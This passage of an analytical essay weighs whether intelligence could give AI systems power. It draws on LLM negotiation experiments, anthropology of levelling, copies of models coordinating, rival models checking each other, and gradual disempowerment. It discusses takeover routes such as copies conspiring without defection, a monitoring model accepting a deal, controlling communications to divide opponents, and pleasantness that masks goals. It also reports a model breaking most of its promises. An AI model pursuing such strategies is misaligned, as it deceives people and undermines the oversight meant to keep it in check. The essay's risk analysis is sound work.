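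Employees whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals each than those whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. One broken bicycle went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

Employees with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for employees with Opus. This was a small pilot among colleagues at an AI company, and a market of strangers might have been less friendly.

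*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found gaps of a similar size between older models in simulated sales of cars, electronics and houses. Compared with a negotiation between two strong models, a weak seller got 9.5% less on average and a weak buyer paid about 2% more. A seller's profit can fall by much more than 9.5% if costs take up most of the price. The weakest models also sometimes broke their instructions, for example by buying something over budget.

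*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found in 9,840 negotiations that a model's general ability is not always a good guide to how well it bargains. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and the study measured each side's share of the total gain. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models, of which GPT-5.2 is the more capable.

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's share of the gain |
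|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 35% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 52% |

GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini as either buyer or seller. But when leading models from different companies negotiated with each other, ability mattered less than each model's bargaining habits. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gain as a seller, because it tended to ask for slightly more than its costs and then concede. Google's Gemini 3 Pro opened with very demanding offers and got 67% as a buyer.

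How long each side could afford to wait mattered more than which model it used. Liang and Xu gave each agent a patience factor, δ, which reduced the value of a late deal:

value of the deal = profit × δ^(rounds − 1)

A deal in the third round is worth 81% of an immediate one to a negotiator with a δ of 0.9, but only 16% to one with a δ of 0.4. In the negotiations between OpenAI's models, buyers got about 67% of the gain when they were patient and the seller was not, and about 26% when only the seller was patient. That 41-point difference is more than twice the 17-point difference between the best and worst pairings in the table.

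Outside an experiment, a bargainer's patience usually comes from savings or other offers, which are resources. This supports the critics, since a clever agent in a weak position did worse than a less clever one in a strong position. However, a more capable agent might find other offers sooner and so improve its position. Agents also don't always make good use of a strong position. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), most models ignored their bargaining strength and tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak.

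A more capable agent may gain nothing if the other side won't cooperate. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes a game in which two players need each other's help to finish. In one of the two roles, GPT-4.1 scored zero against a weaker model, Qwen-3-30B, which refused trades that would have helped them both. When the roles were swapped, the weaker model accepted help until it had finished and then stopped cooperating. It kept only 6% of its promises to pay for its partner. When software enforced the agreements, the two did well together, but the stronger model gave up some of its own score to help the weaker one.

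An agent's manner can also affect whether it finds partners. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all running on the same model. Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals, while dominant agents claimed more of the value in the deals they reached. An AI system seeking allies would have reason to be pleasant whatever its goals, so people can infer little about those goals from its friendliness.

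These gains, such as a 13% better price on second-hand goods, are far too small to make a system powerful by themselves. They could add up over millions of trades, and they would go to the agent's owner unless the agent could keep them. It is more worrying that the losers did not notice, because people can't organise against an advantage they don't know about.

### Coalitions against a would-be ruler

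The anthropologist Christopher Boehm studied how people in small societies stop anyone from ruling them. The strongest chimpanzees in a group usually control the rest, but people in these societies combine to control anyone who tries to dominate them. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. He thought that most people in such societies would like to be in charge, but would rather all be equal than have someone else in charge.

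People often resist a potential leader early, before anyone has much power. The anthropologist Richard Lee found that the !Kung of the Kalahari belittled even a splendid kill so that a successful hunter would not start to think of himself as a chief.

Cheng (2020), in *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy*, argues that this resistance, which she calls levelling, makes dominance an unstable way to hold rank. She describes a four-month study of student teams in which dominant members gained influence at first but lost most or all of it by the fourth week, while the influence of prestigious members kept growing. In a month-long study of business students, however, the influence of dominant members grew, so the speed of the decline is uncertain.

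Levelling is also hard to organise, because everyone gains if a bully falls but whoever acts first takes most of the risk. Cheng notes that dominant individuals protect themselves by restricting information, dividing their opponents and using allies against critics. An AI system that ran a country's communications could do the first two very well. Many dictators have survived for decades this way, so a majority coalition may fail even against a human.

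People rarely form such coalitions against someone with prestige. They might well unite against an AI system that threatened them. But most people would not want to restrain one that cured diseases and gave good advice, and they could give it a great deal of influence before it did anything threatening.

Cheng describes some limits on prestige. In many foraging societies, the best hunters have no right to distribute the meat, and their families get no larger share. Among the Tsimane, respected leaders don't take more than others. These societies benefit from exceptional skill without letting it turn into control over resources. A similar rule for AI would let people use a system's work while denying it money, property or the right to appoint anyone. The rule works for hunters because everyone can see the meat, but it would be harder to enforce on an AI system whose work few people could check.

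### Copies and rivals

A would-be ruler also needs a coalition. Human rulers depend on officers and officials who have their own ambitions and may change sides. Some of Patel's readers argue that AI systems would not have this problem, because a model can copy itself, share memories with the copies and give them all the same goal.

Copying could remove an important check on conspiracies. Suppose that 200 people join a plot and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the plotters are copies that always make the same decision, the chance is 99%, however many there are. (The numbers are invented, and real copies would see different information and sometimes decide differently.)

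But copies do not automatically work together. In the trading game, Qwen-3-30B broke its promises to its own copies 94% of the time. The Claude agents in Anthropic's market haggled with one another over the price of a bicycle. Each copy was instructed to get the best result for itself or for a particular person, so the copies' goals conflicted.

Whether copies of a model would cooperate therefore depends largely on what their goal refers to. If each copy's goal is to win its own game, the copies are rivals. If their shared goal is a change in the world, such as more research on a disease, it makes no difference which copy achieves it, so they have good reason to cooperate. Developers might reduce the risk by training each copy to pursue only its own task, but this would not help if the copies could each do their task better by working together.

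Copies of an AI system are also vulnerable because they are alike. Developers can test one copy thoroughly and learn a lot about the rest, and a trick that stops one may stop them all. Human conspirators differ from one another, so a government that understands one of them may still fail to predict another.

Systems from competing companies might hold each other in check, as rival officials do. For example, a company could ask a competitor's model to inspect its own model's work. Rivalry is a weaker safeguard if the two systems can make a deal. When Liang and Xu paired leading models from three companies, all 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement. The models were told to trade and both could gain from it, so the experiment is little evidence of whether a model assigned to inspect another would accept a bribe. It does suggest that systems from different developers can easily understand one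 another well enough to bargain.

People could also ally with AI systems against other AI systems. The likely conflict might then be between mixed coalitions, like the one that took Tenochtitlan, instead of between humans and machines. The people on the winning side would still need some way to control their AI allies afterwards.

### Ability in groups

Patel takes from the economist Garett Jones the view that intelligence does more for whole societies than for individuals. In *Hive Mind* (2015), Jones argues that a country's average test score predicts its prosperity much better than a person's score predicts their income. He suggests that people in higher-scoring countries save more, cooperate more, and can make complicated products that one careless worker would ruin. Patel's own example is Britain, which he thinks was able to build an empire partly because it had many inventors like Trevithick.

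The data on national IQ are poor. Many of the figures come from a collection by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who often relied on small and unrepresentative samples. They put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. In a 2010 systematic review, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues estimated it at about 82 and doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Western countries. Prosperity also raises scores through better schooling, food and health, which explains at least part of the correlation between national IQ and wealth. Scores on international school tests, which use better samples, also correlate with economic growth, but the direction of causation is unclear there too.

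Even with perfect data, a high correlation between countries would not prove that ability matters more in groups. Suppose that ability and income have a correlation of 0.3 among individuals, and that people live in towns of 400 whose average ability varies with an SD of 0.5. Luck and other personal differences largely cancel out in a town's average. The correlation between the towns' average ability and average income would then be

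0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.048²) ≈ 0.95

although nobody gains anything from having clever neighbours. Here 0.15 is the spread in average income due to ability (0.3 × 0.5), and 0.048 is the spread due to everything else. To show a benefit to the group, researchers would have to find that an extra point of ability brings more income when the whole town has it than when one person does. Jones claims this too, but it is the claim most exposed to doubts about cause and effect.

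Experiments on small groups avoid some of these difficulties. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave a variety of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, which the researchers attributed to "collective intelligence". It was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence, and was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking.

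Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested this in 2017 in three studies with 312 people and found nearly the opposite. The members' IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and turn-taking made no difference. In 2021, Woolley and others combined 22 studies with more than 5,000 people and again found that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' skills. That is much more data, but some of it comes from researchers with an interest in the original idea. Both sides' results are consistent with ability and coordination both mattering.

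For AI systems, coordination may be the easier part, since copies can share everything they know and need not compete for promotion. But copies may also share their mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, whereas 101 equally accurate copies that all make the same errors will be right only 60% of the time. A group of different models would probably make better decisions than a group of identical ones but be harder to coordinate.

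### Automated firms

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", without any single AI outthinking the world. Such a firm could copy its best engineer a thousand times and run all day. It would pay for cooperation, as companies do now. People can buy cheap electricity from a supplier without trusting its character, so this is a convincing reply to Patel's own argument about trust.

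One reader objects that outcompeting is not very different from outthinking. Amazon wins customers partly because it is very good at working out what to stock and where to build warehouses. If the reader is right, an automated firm's intelligence would bring it power through the market, and Patel's claim that intelligence brings individuals little power would matter less than it first seems.

Companies also have owners and must obey the law. A successful automated firm makes its shareholders rich, and a court can still close it. The firm's AI systems would gain power of their own only if the owners stopped supervising them, or if governments came to depend on the firm too much to enforce the law against it.

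People might also keep trading with one another. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) presents a mathematical model with two capable AI agents and two less capable humans. A human who buys from the machines without selling them anything gradually runs out of money, as does a machine that buys from humans without selling to them. One stable outcome is therefore two separate economies, one of machines and one of humans. This is reassuring only if humans keep what they need to live on. Both economies would need land and energy, and the richer one could outbid the other for them.

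### Handing over authority

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it, as Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They point out that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these institutions have needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.

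If AI systems did this work more cheaply, organisations would have a reason to replace people, and those that did not would fall behind. Workers would lose the power to strike. A government that raised its money from automated companies would depend less on its citizens' consent, and one with automated police would not have to worry about officers disobeying. These changes would reinforce one another. For example, companies that grew wealthier could press for laws that favoured them, and those laws would increase their wealth further.

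In this account, no system needs to want power or to be more intelligent than a competent employee. LeCun's objection that machines would have no wish to dominate therefore does not apply. Patel's point about cooperation does not apply either, since each step would help people and so they would cooperate.

Levelling would be difficult because people would have no bully to unite against. Most would see a cheaper service or a quicker decision. Someone who refused to use AI would bear the higher price or longer wait alone, while everyone would share the benefit of keeping people in charge.

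Kulveit and his co-authors may underestimate how well people can protect themselves. Countries with large oil revenues also depend less on taxpayers, and many are undemocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Citizens who can still vote could use their votes to tax automated companies or require a human to hold certain offices. If AI systems reliably served their users, they could also warn users that they were giving away too much power and help them organise a response.

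Such measures would work best early on. A hospital that lets an AI system choose treatments can go back to its doctors next month. After twenty years, it may have no doctors who can still do the work, and a tax office or an army could lose its skills in the same way. People would still have the legal right to take their authority back, but they might have to close the hospital to do so.
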